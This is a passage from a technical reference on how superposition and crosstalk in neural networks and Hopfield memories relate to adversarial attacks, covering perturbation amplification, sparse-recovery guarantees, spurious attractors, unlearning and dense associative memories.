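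The clearest evidence that it does so comes from Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained models to memorize the connections of a large graph in which many equally long paths branch out from a single root. The models also had to name the whole path from the root to a given endpoint, and were tested on endpoints whose paths they had never seen in full. If the embeddings were random keys to a lookup table, finding even the first step would require chaining as many lookups as the path has connections. Learning to do this without intermediate guidance should take time exponential in the path's length. Yet transformers succeeded even on very large graphs, as did Mamba models, which have a different design.

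The embeddings explain this success because their overlaps reflected how close two points were in the graph, even for points that had never appeared together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory and contrast it with associative memory, in which overlaps between keys are meaningless. They also suggest that geometric memory may make models invent associations between related items.

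Such structure makes the random-walk estimate of crosstalk unreliable. If related items overlap positively and tend to be active together, their contributions share a sign, so the total grows in proportion to their number instead of its square root. For 100 overlaps of 0.03, the total is 3 instead of a typical 0.3.

The evidence for reasoning with geometric memory comes from artificial tasks, and it is still unclear how far it extends to language. Interference can also look random when the features are unrelated. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network, with 100 independent features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The intended weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy bore no relation to those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still differed between the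 copies.

### Interference that improves the readout

Overlap between correlated features can even be useful. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network represents both in a single dimension by vectors with the same direction and length 1/√2. The readout of the first word is then ½a₁ + ½a₂. When both words are present, this is 1, half from the signal and half from interference. If only the first word is present, both readouts are ½, so the network underestimates the first word and reads the second as half present.

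Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues generalized this example in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). If all the inputs lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the network has, a linear network can project onto that subspace. The interference then supplies exactly the part of each feature that the signal lacks. The pseudo-inverse rule for Hopfield networks uses the same kind of projection, but here the features correspond to the Hopfield network's units, and whole inputs correspond to its patterns.

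To see whether this happens with realistic data, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out common function words. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. A network called an autoencoder compressed each input into far fewer dimensions and then reconstructed it using a ReLU. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also use a ReLU for this step, but here the features had the correlations of real text.

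With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often the months occur together. "December" contributed to the readout of "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months almost cancelled out. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in real text the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance in the word's presence. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

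The network handled some words differently. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, while another 4,073 words required the ReLU. Helpful interference was more prominent with fewer dimensions or with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The projection can work with much shorter feature directions than filtering, which needs every direction to have a length close to 1. Prieto and colleagues cannot fully explain when each mechanism dominates, and their autoencoder is far simpler than a language model.

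Premise 3 therefore needs a correction. On ordinary inputs, crosstalk may be large and still harmless because it is consistent with what the input contains, and removing it would make "Beatles" harder to read.

### Thresholds and repeated updates

A Hopfield unit also has a threshold, since it takes only the sign of its field and so discards any crosstalk too small to flip that sign. But the unit must always be +1 or −1. Most features are absent from any given input, and a ReLU with a negative bias can set their readouts to exactly zero.

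Consider 10,000 features with random directions in 1,000 dimensions, 20 of them active with strength 1. The crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Without a threshold, practically all the absent features would have nonzero readouts; with a threshold of 0.5, only about two would. If 80 features are active, the standard deviation rises to 0.28 and the number of false readouts to about 380. In general, the share of absent features that wrongly appear is

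Φ(−θ/√(k/d)),

where θ is the threshold. This is the one-step error formula of the Hopfield network, with θ in place of the signal and k/d in place of the load.

The threshold does not remove crosstalk from the readouts of features that are present. These readouts become 0.5 plus or minus the crosstalk, which passes to the next layer along with the signal. Shi and colleagues note that a larger negative bias filters out more interference but also shrinks the signal further.

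The one-step formula also applies to superposed features because it describes a single readout. The limit of 0.138 patterns per unit depends on errors feeding back into the crosstalk over repeated updates, so it does not carry over to a feedforward network, which applies each layer's weights only once to an input.

Errors can still pass from layer to layer, but they don't have to accumulate. Shi and colleagues describe a network, designed by Adler and Shavit, that computes, for pairs of features, whether both are present, while keeping its inputs and outputs in superposition. Such networks can be chained to any depth without errors building up if at most two features are active in each input. Because the network was designed rather than trained, this result does not establish that ordinary training controls errors.

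A feedforward classifier also has no basins of attraction, because it has no dynamics that return a slightly altered input to the original. It does assign a region of inputs to each class, but the boundaries depend on what the layers have learned, and no energy function guarantees a minimum distance between an input and the nearest boundary.

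## From random crosstalk to crosstalk chosen by an attacker

The estimate √(k/d) for the crosstalk on a readout relies on random directions, for which the active features that push the readout up nearly cancel those that push it down. According to premise 4, an attacker can make a small change to the input that causes these contributions to push in the same direction. How much the attacker gains depends on what they can change and how the size of the change is measured. The worked numbers in this section are this reference's own calculations for idealized networks with random directions or random patterns.

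### Small changes to many features

In the earlier example, M = 10,000 features have random directions in d = 1,000 dimensions, and k = 20 of these features are present with strength 1. The crosstalk on the readout of an absent feature i is then typically 0.14.

Now let an attacker change the strength of every other feature by δ, upwards if its direction overlaps positively with vᵢ and downwards if it overlaps negatively. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the readout rises by

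δ Σ |vⱼ·vᵢ| ≈ δM √(2/(πd)).

The factor √(2/(πd)) is the average size of the overlap between two random directions, here about 0.025. With δ = 0.01, the attacker raises the readout by 2.5 while changing each feature by at most a hundredth of its full strength. If the signs of these changes were random, the change in the readout would have a standard deviation of δ√(M/d), or about 0.03, which is about 1/80 of the increase from chosen signs.

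| Change to the features | Crosstalk on one readout |
|---|---|
| 20 random features present with strength 1 | typically 0.14 in either direction |
| All features changed by 0.01 with random signs | typically 0.03 in either direction |
| All features changed by 0.01 with chosen signs | 2.5 |
| 20 chosen features present with strength 1 | 2.0 |

As the last row shows, an attacker can use just 20 features instead of thousands of small changes. The 20 features that overlap most with vᵢ have overlaps of about 0.10 each. An input containing only these 20 is as sparse as an ordinary one, but it makes feature i look twice as strong as a feature that is really present.

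The figure of 2.5 holds only if strengths can fall below zero. If they can't, as after a ReLU, the attacker can only raise the features with positive overlaps, and the effect halves to about 1.3.

Many small contributions also add up in the linear classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, where the contributions come directly from pixels. Gorton and Lewis use the gap between typical and worst-case crosstalk to interpret adversarial training. They suggest informally that ordinary training keeps the average crosstalk low, while adversarial training has to keep the maximum low.

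### Attacks of limited length

Although each change is only 0.01, 10,000 of them form a vector of length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which is as long as the change that switches one feature fully on. The attacker could have used a change of the same length to raise feature i itself by 1, without any crosstalk.

The best way to use a given length ε is to change each feature in proportion to its overlap with vᵢ. Crosstalk then raises the readout by

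ε √(Σ (vⱼ·vᵢ)²) ≈ ε √(M/d),

which is 3.2ε in the example. If all the directions were at right angles, the attacker could only change the target feature itself, and the readout would rise by ε. By this measure, superposition makes the attack about three times as strong. If the limit applies to the largest change in any feature, the factor is about 250. Anyone who compares the robustness of networks with more and less superposition therefore has to state which limit they used.

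Training cannot remove the factor √(M/d), because it cannot bring the average squared overlap much below that of random directions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) proves this bound using the matrix Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ, whose d eigenvalues add up to M. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared overlaps, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. This sum is smallest when all the eigenvalues equal M/d, which makes it M²/d. The average squared gain per readout is therefore at least M/d, or 10 in the example, compared with 11 for random directions.

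The arrangement matters far more if the limit is on the largest change to any one feature. Suppose a network stores 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. If their directions are random, an attacker who changes each feature by δ and chooses the signs can produce crosstalk of about 50δ. If the network instead arranges the same features as 1,000 pairs of opposite directions, with the pairs at right angles to one another, each feature overlaps only with its partner, so the crosstalk is at most δ.

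### How thresholds raise the cost

Suppose each readout has a threshold of 0.5, and a later layer receives only the amount above it. The attacker now needs δ above 0.002 to make an absent feature appear. To make it appear with strength 1, the attacker needs crosstalk of 1.5 instead of 1, which raises the required δ from 0.004 to 0.006. The threshold raises the required δ by a fixed 0.002, but the contributions still add up.

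A threshold in an earlier layer can weaken the attack much more. In the original calculation, the attacker could change all 10,000 features a little. But if each feature's strength is the output of a ReLU with a negative bias, a small push leaves most absent features at exactly zero. In the extreme case, the attacker can adjust only the 20 features that are already present. With δ = 0.01, this moves the readout by 20 × 0.01 × 0.025 = 0.005, one five-hundredth of the original effect.

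Real networks should lie between these two cases, because some absent features will be just below their thresholds on any given input. The strength of the attack then depends on how many features are this close and whether the attacker can push the right ones above threshold.

### Changes to the hidden vector

If the attacker instead changes the activation vector h directly, a change Δ of length ε moves the readout of feature i by vᵢ·Δ, which is at most ε because vᵢ has length 1. This bound does not depend on the number of stored features, so storing more of them does not make a readout more sensitive to such a change.

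The earlier figures are consistent with this limit because the small changes to the features add up to a large change in h. In the example with δ = 0.01, h moves by about 2.7, nearly all of it along vᵢ, while its original length is about 4.5. An attacker who could move h that far could just add 2.5vᵢ to it. The amplification happens before the readout, when the network sums the feature directions to form h.

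If a network computes h = Ex from an input x, where E is a matrix, an input change of length ε can move the readout by at most ε times the length of Eᵀvᵢ. Stevinson and colleagues derive their formula for the optimal attack on a linear bottleneck from the same inequality. If E never lengthens a vector, no input change of length ε can move any readout by more than ε, however many features the layer stores.

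In a toy network that gives each feature its own input, the columns of E are the feature directions, so the factor √(M/d) applies in full. In an image classifier, however, each pixel affects many features, so there may be no small image change that raises and lowers 10,000 features in the required pattern. Shi and colleagues also caution that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

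Gorton and Lewis argue that the vulnerability compounds because the attacker can exploit interference again at each layer. If each of three layers amplified a change by a factor of 3.2, the total amplification could reach 32. This upper limit is reached only if the change coming out of each layer is the most damaging one for the next.

Superposition can also help an attacker by shrinking margins. If a classifier represents M classes by equally spaced directions in a plane, a unit activation vector along its own class's direction is sin(π/M) from the nearest boundary. This distance is 0.59 for five classes and 0.03 for a hundred. The effect is much weaker in high dimensions. Among 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a given direction typically has an overlap of about 0.12 with its closest neighbour. The distance to the boundary between them is then 0.66, compared with 0.71 for two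 directions at right angles.

Margins shrink more when several features are present, because ordinary crosstalk brings some readouts close to their thresholds. With 10 of the 10,000 features present, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the highest readout among the 9,990 absent features is typically about 0.38. An attacker who doesn't mind which false feature appears can push that readout past a threshold of 0.5 by moving h only 0.12. Without overlap, the attacker would have to move h by 0.5.

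Premise 4 therefore holds for an attacker who can set the features. For an attacker who can only change pixels, it requires evidence that the earlier layers amplify the right combination of changes, or that some readouts have very small margins on ordinary inputs.

### Chosen errors in a Hopfield network

In a Hopfield network, the attacker can choose which bits of the starting state to flip. Consider N = 1,000 units and P = 50 random patterns, with the network in one of these patterns. The margin of a typical unit i is about 1. Flipping another bit j lowers this margin by

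2(1 + Bⱼ)/N.

Among the other 49 patterns, Bⱼ is the number in which units i and j have the same relation (equal or opposite) as in the target pattern, minus the number in which they don't. For random patterns, Bⱼ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7.

Fifty random flips lower the margin by about 0.1 on average, give or take 0.1 depending on which bits they hit. Flipping the 50 bits with the highest Bⱼ, which average about 14, lowers it by about 1.5, more than enough to give unit i the wrong value at its next update. Roughly 30 well-chosen flips would be enough, whereas random flips would have to change about half of the bits. The weakest of the 1,000 units has a margin of about 0.3, so about seven well-chosen flips can give it the wrong value.

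Under Komlos and Paturi's general rule, each well-chosen flip changes a unit's margin by an amount proportional to √P/N, so a number of flips proportional to N/√P can reverse that unit. They conclude that updating all units once cannot correct every error of this size, though it can correct most random errors that affect far more bits.

But the state can stay in the basin of attraction even when one unit takes the wrong value. The 50 flips were chosen to reduce unit i's margin as much as possible, and most other units keep large margins. If all units update at once, only two or three of the 1,000 should be wrong afterwards. With so few errors, unit i has nearly its original margin at the next update and returns to its correct value.

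To defeat recall, an attacker has to mislead many units at once, and Komlos and Paturi proved that a small set of errors cannot do this. If a share ρ of the bits is wrong, there are at most e^(hN) ways to choose the wrong bits, where h = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ). For random patterns, the probability that a given choice misleads many units is so small that it stays close to zero even when multiplied by this number. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one update reduces a share ρ of wrong bits to about ρ³ if ρ is above the load α, and to about αρ² if ρ is below α. The errors therefore disappear after a number of updates that grows only as ln ln N.

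This argument proves their guarantee for up to 2.4% wrong bits, which covers at most 36 patterns for 1,000 units. At a small but fixed load, the state ends near the target pattern rather than exactly on it. The example has 50 patterns and 5% wrong bits, so its recovery is an estimate that no theorem covers.

Larger sets of chosen errors can succeed. Two random patterns of 1,000 bits differ in about 500 places. Flipping 250 of these bits in one pattern leaves the state equally far from both, and the network can't return to both from there. A guarantee that covers every choice of errors and every stored pattern must therefore be limited to errors in fewer than 25% of the bits.

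In a feedforward classifier, which has no further updates, the attack has succeeded as soon as one wrong class score exceeds the right one.

### Guarantees for most sparse inputs and for all of them

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than the vector has entries. Here, the sparse vector is the list of feature strengths and the measurements are the d numbers in h. *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (2010) distinguishes two types of guarantee. Under a nonuniform guarantee, a random matrix will, with high probability, allow the recovery of one given sparse vector, whereas under a uniform guarantee the same matrix works for every sparse vector.

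The difference is crucial for an attacker, who knows the feature directions before choosing the input. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features out of 10,000. Even if recovery failed for only one in a billion of these combinations, the attacker would still have about 4 × 10⁵² that work. In *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, by contrast, requiring recovery of all stored patterns instead of most only halves the capacity, because there are only P patterns.

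The simplest uniform guarantee uses the largest overlap μ between any two directions. If k features are present with strengths of at most 1, the crosstalk on any readout is at most kμ. Among 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, μ is about 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, this guarantees correct detection only if at most two features are present. Bandeira and colleagues prove that μ cannot be smaller than

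√((M − d)/(d(M − 1))),

which is 0.03 here. Even directions that reached this minimum would raise the guaranteed number only to 16.

When there are many more features than dimensions, the minimum μ is close to 1/√d, so this argument cannot guarantee much more than √d features at a time, a limit known as the square-root bottleneck. *Lossless Analog Compression* (2018) gives a similar condition, k < ½(1 + 1/μ), for more powerful recovery methods. It allows three features for the random directions and 17 for the ideal ones.

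The requirements are much milder for random inputs. Bandeira and colleagues cite a theorem for vectors in which both the set of active features and the signs of their strengths are random. If the directions are evenly spread in a suitable sense, a width proportional to k ln M is enough to recover such a vector with high probability. They warn that real signals seldom fit the assumption of randomness. In natural images, for instance, the large coefficients that describe fine detail cluster along edges. A combination chosen by an attacker fits the assumption even less.

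### The width that linear readouts need

The square-root bottleneck might have been only a weakness of the argument from μ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, proved that linear readouts have nearly the same limit whatever the argument. They allow each feature to have a readout vector bᵢ that differs from its direction vᵢ. Every readout must be within ε of the feature's true strength for every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, a width proportional to k² ln M is sufficient, and the necessary width is at least proportional to

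(k²/ln k) ln(M/k).

The proof that k² ln M is sufficient uses random directions. If d is large enough, no two of them overlap by more than ε/k, so k features together cannot produce crosstalk above ε.

The proof that a nearly quadratic width is necessary constructs an attack:

1. A theorem by Alon implies that if d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features includes two that interfere by more than ε/k.
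2. Since this is true of every such group, there must be many interfering pairs. A count based on Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and connections, then shows that some readout picks up interference of more than ε/k from at least 2k features.
3. At least k of these 2k features interfere with the same sign.
4. An input with these k features present at full strength produces crosstalk above ε.

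The last two steps are the purest example of premise 4. If a layer is too narrow, a linear readout must fail on some sparse combination of features, whatever directions the network has learned for them.

Adding a threshold does not remove this limit. Garg and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form for features that are either present or absent, even if each readout has a bias and passes through an increasing activation function. Such a function preserves order, so it cannot correctly separate two cases that the linear readout puts in the wrong order.

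The constants are also large. With ε = 0.5 and k = 20, the random construction needs a width of more than 6,400 ln M. For 10,000 features this is about 59,000 dimensions, nearly six times the 10,000 needed to give each feature its own dimension. The construction saves dimensions only above about 72,000 features. For a fixed k, however, the number of features it can store grows exponentially with the width.

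Sparse optimization is a more powerful decoder and needs much less width. It searches for the feature strengths that reproduce h exactly and have the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, it recovers every input with k active features from a width proportional to k ln(M/k). Doubling k slightly less than doubles this width, but quadruples the width in the guarantee for linear readouts. At intermediate widths, h contains all the information about the features, but no set of linear readouts can extract it for every input. A network's next layer applies one fixed set of readouts and does not perform sparse optimization. Garg and colleagues leave open what a two-layer decoder could achieve.

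Shi and colleagues point out that the quadratic requirement applies to the worst input, and that average accuracy can behave differently. A network can therefore have far fewer dimensions than the guarantee requires and still read nearly all ordinary inputs correctly. In the running example, only about two absent features exceed a threshold of 0.5, although the guarantee based on μ covers at most two active features.

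Uniform guarantees in compressed sensing cover even inputs chosen by an attacker, provided that the inputs are sparse. Gorton and Lewis write that compressed sensing guarantees recovery only under random conditions, not adversarial ones, but this is true only of nonuniform guarantees. The uniform guarantees for sparse inputs don't cover the attack with 10,000 changes of 0.01, because it isn't sparse. For inputs that are only approximately sparse, a standard bound, which Bandeira and colleagues set as an exercise, limits the total error to a constant multiple of the total strength outside the k largest features, and the constant is at least 2. That leftover strength is about 100 in the attack, so the bound allows a total error of 200 or more, while the 20 features that are really present have a total strength of only 20.

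An attacker may not even need to know the directions. A linear sketch uses a matrix, usually a random one, to compress a long vector into a short one that can be used to estimate properties of the original, such as its length. The usual guarantees assume that the input does not depend on the matrix. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that an attacker who can submit inputs and see the estimates can find inputs on which the sketch fails. The attack works against every linear sketch, even one almost as long as the original vector, and the number of inputs it needs is polynomial in the sketch's length. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) lowers this number to roughly the square of the sketch's length, regardless of how the system computes its answers. These theorems are about estimates of length, not readouts of features, but they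 show that keeping the matrix secret may not be enough to preserve a guarantee that assumes independent inputs.

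## Spurious attractors and dense associative memories

Crosstalk in a Hopfield network flips individual bits of a recalled pattern and also creates spurious attractors, which are stable states that are not stored patterns. Researchers have tried to remove these attractors since the early 1980s. A later remedy for crosstalk, a steeper energy function, also led to the best-known claim that an associative memory can resist adversarial attacks.

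### Mixtures of stored patterns

Under the Hebbian rule, the energy of a state depends only on its overlaps with the stored patterns. If m^μ is the overlap with pattern μ, then, apart from a constant,

E = −(N/2) Σ (m^μ)², with the sum running over the P patterns.

A stored pattern has an overlap of 1 with itself and nearly 0 with the others, so its energy is about −N/2. But the formula also gives low energy to a state that overlaps moderately with several patterns.

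In a mixture of three random patterns, each unit takes the value that at least two of the patterns have there. All three patterns agree at a quarter of the units, and each pattern differs from the other two at a different quarter. Each pattern therefore matches the mixture at three quarters of the units and differs from it at one quarter, which gives an overlap of ¾ − ¼ = ½. As Dehghani notes, the energy of the mixture is then −(N/2)(¼ + ¼ + ¼) = −3N/8, higher than the −N/2 of a stored pattern.

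The mixture is nevertheless stable at low loads. The field on unit i is

hᵢ ≈ ½(ξᵢ^1 + ξᵢ^2 + ξᵢ^3) + crosstalk from the other patterns.

The sum in brackets is ±3 or ±1 and always has the sign of the majority, so each unit's margin is 3/2 where the three patterns agree and ½ where they don't. At a load of 0.01, crosstalk exceeds ½ in the wrong direction at about 3 units in 10 million. At a load of 0.1, it would flip about 4% of the mixture's bits in one update, compared with 0.08% for a stored pattern. Mixtures therefore become unstable at lower loads than stored patterns do.

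With two patterns, the votes cancel at half of the units, so no majority holds those units in place. Mixtures of five, seven or any other odd number of patterns can be stable. A network with only 10 patterns has 960 three-pattern mixtures, because there are 120 possible triples and each pattern in a triple can enter the vote with either sign.

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, illustrated such a state with names and colours. A network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" may recall "Walter, grey". In their 16-unit version, the first two memories have the same first half and opposite second halves. The recalled state takes its first half from these two memories, which together outweigh the third, and its second half from the third memory, because the first two cancel there. The recalled state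 has an overlap of exactly ½ with each of the three memories.

Two other kinds of unstored state are the negatives of stored patterns and spin-glass states. Squaring the overlaps removes their signs, so the negative of every stored pattern is as stable as the pattern itself. A network that has stored a black letter on white will also recall a white letter on black. Spin-glass states, named after a type of disordered magnet, have no substantial overlap with any single pattern and result from the combined effect of very many patterns. At loads above 0.051, the states of lowest energy are spin-glass states.

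Random noise in the updates can remove some of these states. Physicists describe the strength of this noise as a temperature, and above a critical temperature the network recalls nothing. For networks with few patterns, *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) showed that mixtures are stable only below 0.46 of the critical temperature, while the patterns and their negatives remain stable all the way up to it.

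### Unlearning

Hopfield and colleagues proposed removing spurious attractors by running the learning rule backwards. The procedure needs no list of the unwanted states:

1. Start the network in a random state.
2. Let it settle into a stable state.
3. Subtract from the weights a small fraction of what the Hebbian rule would add to store that state.
4. Repeat with a new random state.

They tried this with five memories in 32 units, subtracting 1% each time. At first, the most accessible memory attracted about three times as many random starting states as the least accessible one. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4, and fewer starting states ended in spurious attractors.

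The energy formula partly explains the effect. Unlearning a state raises the energy of every state in proportion to its squared overlap with the unlearned one. When the network unlearns a three-pattern mixture, the mixture's energy rises four times as much as that of each of its three patterns. Deep valleys also tend to be wide, so random starts lead to them more often and unlearning makes them shallower. But the network also unlearns a real memory whenever it settles into one, and Hopfield and colleagues warned that too much unlearning eventually destroys the real memories. *Unlearning Increases the Storage Capacity of Content Addressable Memories* reports that unlearning also substantially increases how much information a network can store.

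### Spurious attractors that represent a class

Some unstored states are useful. Suppose the network stores several noisy copies of one original, each with 20% of its bits wrong at random. A mixture state that takes the majority vote of three copies has about 10% of its bits wrong, and one that takes the majority vote of nine has about 2% wrong. Both mixtures are closer to the original than any stored copy.

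McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, call such a state a prototype. In their experiments, its basin of attraction grew with the number of copies and with how closely they agreed. The network could forget the individual copies and still recall what they had in common. *Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming* (2023) describes this process as many small valleys merging into one wide valley around the original. But *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) points out that with a moderate number of copies, the network may recall neither the copies nor the prototype. There are then too many copies to store individually but too few to form a strong prototype.

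### Adversarial examples and rubbish images

Adversarial examples resemble spurious attractors in that both produce confident answers that nobody intended. However, an adversarial example lies close to a correctly classified input, whereas a spurious attractor is usually far from every stored pattern. For example, a three-pattern mixture differs from each of its patterns in 25% of the bits.

In a Hopfield network, the counterpart of an adversarial example is a starting state close to a stored pattern but outside its basin of attraction. Recall from such a state may end in a spurious attractor or another stored pattern.

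Removing every spurious attractor would not remove adversarial examples. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) examines autoencoders trained to reproduce a set of images. When the output is repeatedly fed back in as input, the training images can act as attractors. Starting one network from 40,000 test photographs and 20,000 images of random noise revealed no spurious attractors. Even without spurious attractors, a network with several attractors must have boundaries between their basins, and an attacker can push an input near a boundary across it.

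*Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) describes a closer analogue of spurious attractors, which it calls rubbish images. These look meaningless to people and lie far from all training data, but a classifier confidently assigns them to a class. One can produce them by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that makes the classifier more certain of, say, a "3". This procedure lowers the classifier's loss step by step, as an associative memory lowers its energy, and a rubbish image is a point where the descent stops. The analogy goes no further, because nobody has shown that rubbish images are mixtures of a few stored items.

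### Higher powers of the overlap

A dense associative memory replaces the square in the energy with a higher power n:

E = −Σ_μ (Σᵢ ξᵢ^μ sᵢ)^n.

Each unit updates by taking whichever of its two states gives the network lower energy. With n = 2, this is the Hopfield network.

Each pattern now influences a unit approximately in proportion to its overlap raised to the power n − 1. In a network of 1,000 units, an unrelated pattern typically has an overlap of 0.03 with the target. Its influence, relative to the target's, is 0.03 for n = 2, about 0.001 for n = 3 and about 0.00003 for n = 4. For random patterns, Dehghani derives a ratio of signal to crosstalk equal to

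√(N^(n−1) / (P (2n − 3)!!)),

where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. The number of patterns the network can store therefore grows as N^(n−1).

| Power n | Standard deviation of the crosstalk, 100 patterns | Patterns stable without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 24,000 |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 4.8 million |

The table assumes 1,000 units and random patterns, with a signal of 1. The last column uses Dehghani's formula N^(n−1)/(2(2n − 3)!! ln N).

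Higher powers also weaken the mixtures. A three-pattern mixture has three overlaps of ½, so its energy is 3/2^n times that of a stored pattern, which is three quarters for n = 2 and three sixteenths for n = 4. The three overlaps are also never exactly equal. With 1,000 units, two of them typically differ by about 0.045, which gives the better-matched pattern about 9% more influence than the other for n = 2 and about 14 times as much for n = 30. One pattern then usually has more influence than the other two combined, and the state moves towards it. Odd powers also remove the reversed patterns, because their negative overlaps now raise the energy.

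### Krotov and Hopfield's experiments with digits

Krotov and Hopfield used this energy to build a classifier in a preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2018. They trained networks with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30 on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Each network had 784 units for the pixels, ten for the classes and 2,000 memories, which were learned weight vectors rather than stored training images. The class units updated only once, so each network worked like a feedforward classifier with one hidden layer and one hidden unit per memory. The hidden units were ordinary ReLUs for n = 2 and raised their positive inputs to about the 29th power for n = 30.

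All four networks misclassified between 1.4% and 1.8% of the test images, but they learned different memories. With n = 2 or 3, a typical memory was a feature, a pattern of light and dark patches that helped the network recognize several digits. With n = 20 or 30, most memories were prototypes, each resembling a single digit.

Krotov and Hopfield looked for rubbish images by starting from random noise and following the gradient towards each of the ten classes. The networks with n = 2 and 3 produced speckled noise, whereas those with n = 20 and 30 produced recognizable digits. Krotov and Hopfield then tested each network's images on the other networks. The network with n = 2 classified its own rubbish images with an average confidence of 98.5%, and the network with n = 3 also classified them with high confidence. The networks with n = 20 and 30 had about 10% confidence on the same images,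 no better than guessing among ten classes.

Krotov and Hopfield made 10,000 adversarial images for each network. They started from real digits and changed the pixels towards the network's second choice, stopping one step past the decision boundary. The images made with n = 2 or 3 looked like the original digit with a little speckle, while those made with n = 30 showed two digits merged, or the original with a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

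The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images made to fool the networks with n = 2 and 3. But images made with n = 30 itself fooled it about 99% of the time, as the procedure guaranteed by continuing until the network changed its answer. The 97% figure therefore measures resistance to attacks designed for other networks, not robust accuracy. Krotov and Hopfield instead argued from how the images looked. If it takes a visible second digit to change the network's answer, a person might be unsure too. This is a reasonable argument for the images they printed, but it doesn't show how small a change could fool the network if an attacker tried to minimize it.

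### Lower crosstalk or prototypes

Raising n reduces crosstalk and also changes the memories from features to prototypes. Krotov and Hopfield's comparison does not separate the two effects, but the effects seem to explain different observations.

Suppose the best memory for the right class has an overlap of 0.6 with an image, and the best memory for a wrong class has an overlap of 0.5. A hundred other memories favour the wrong class with overlaps of 0.05 each. For n = 2, the hundred weak memories contribute 5 in total and outweigh the two strong ones. For n = 30, they contribute almost nothing, and the best memory for the right class has about 200 times the influence of the best one for the wrong class. An attack that works by adjusting many weak contributions therefore fails when transferred to n = 30, as the crosstalk account would predict.

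Lower crosstalk does not protect the two strongest memories from an attack. If the attacker lowers the first overlap to 0.54 and raises the second to 0.55, the wrong memory dominates for every n. The attacker can raise an overlap directly by adding a faint copy of the memory to the image. The attack then looks like speckle if the memory is a speckled feature, and like a faint "3" if the memory is a prototype of a "3". Attacks on the n = 30 network therefore look meaningful because its memories are prototypes.

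Krotov and Hopfield also raised the power of the activation function in ordinary deep networks. These networks were more robust to adversarial inputs than networks with ReLUs, but less robust than the dense associative memories. This is some evidence that the training procedure or the kind of memories it produces also matters. Dehghani likewise warns against assuming that a network will be robust just because it has high-degree activations.

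Other results also suggest that higher-order interactions do not guarantee robustness. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks trained to rely on simple or complex interactions between their inputs. On two sets of tabular data, networks that relied on high-order interactions were the most vulnerable to PGD, and those that relied on low-order ones were the most robust. This does not contradict Krotov and Hopfield, because "order" here means the number of other inputs on which the joint effect of two inputs depends, while their n is the power to which an overlap is raised.

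*Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) makes the best theoretical case for prototypes. In its model, a teacher network holds one pattern and generates noisy examples of it. A student network stores the examples as its memories and has to recover the teacher's pattern. With little noise, each example resembles the pattern and acts as a prototype. With a lot of noise, each example has almost no overlap with the pattern, and only many examples together reveal it. Thériault and Tantari compare these noisy examples to features.

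In the noisy case, an attacker can replace a share ε of the pattern's bits with the corresponding bits of one stored example. All the examples together pull the student back towards the pattern with a strength proportional to A(1 − ε)^(n−1), where A grows with the number of examples. The chosen example pulls the student towards itself with a strength proportional to ε^(n−1). The student recovers the pattern as long as the first pull is stronger, so the largest share it can tolerate is

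ε* = A^(1/(n−1)) / (1 + A^(1/(n−1))).

For n = 4 and A = 0.1, this is 32%. Because the example already matches the pattern on half the bits, the attack changes only about 16% of all bits. The formula agreed well with simulations of 1,024 units. Random changes are much less effective because they don't create a substantial overlap with any one example.

The attack is harmless when there is little noise, because the chosen example, where the student may still end up, is nearly the same as the pattern.

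This model differs from the crosstalk account in two ways. First, storing more examples makes the student more robust, because the examples share a common pattern and their contributions reinforce it. Second, the attack works through a single memory, whereas premise 4 describes many small contributions. Thériault and Tantari suggest testing whether gradient-based attacks on other networks also depend on only a few weights, and *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) repeats this suggestion. Such a test could help distinguish the two explanations.

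Thériault and Tantari acknowledge an important gap in the model. Its teacher has only one pattern, so an attacker has no second class to push an input into. The model explains why confusing two prototypes of the same digit does no harm, but it does not show that turning a "3" into an "8" is difficult.

### Attacks on image recall

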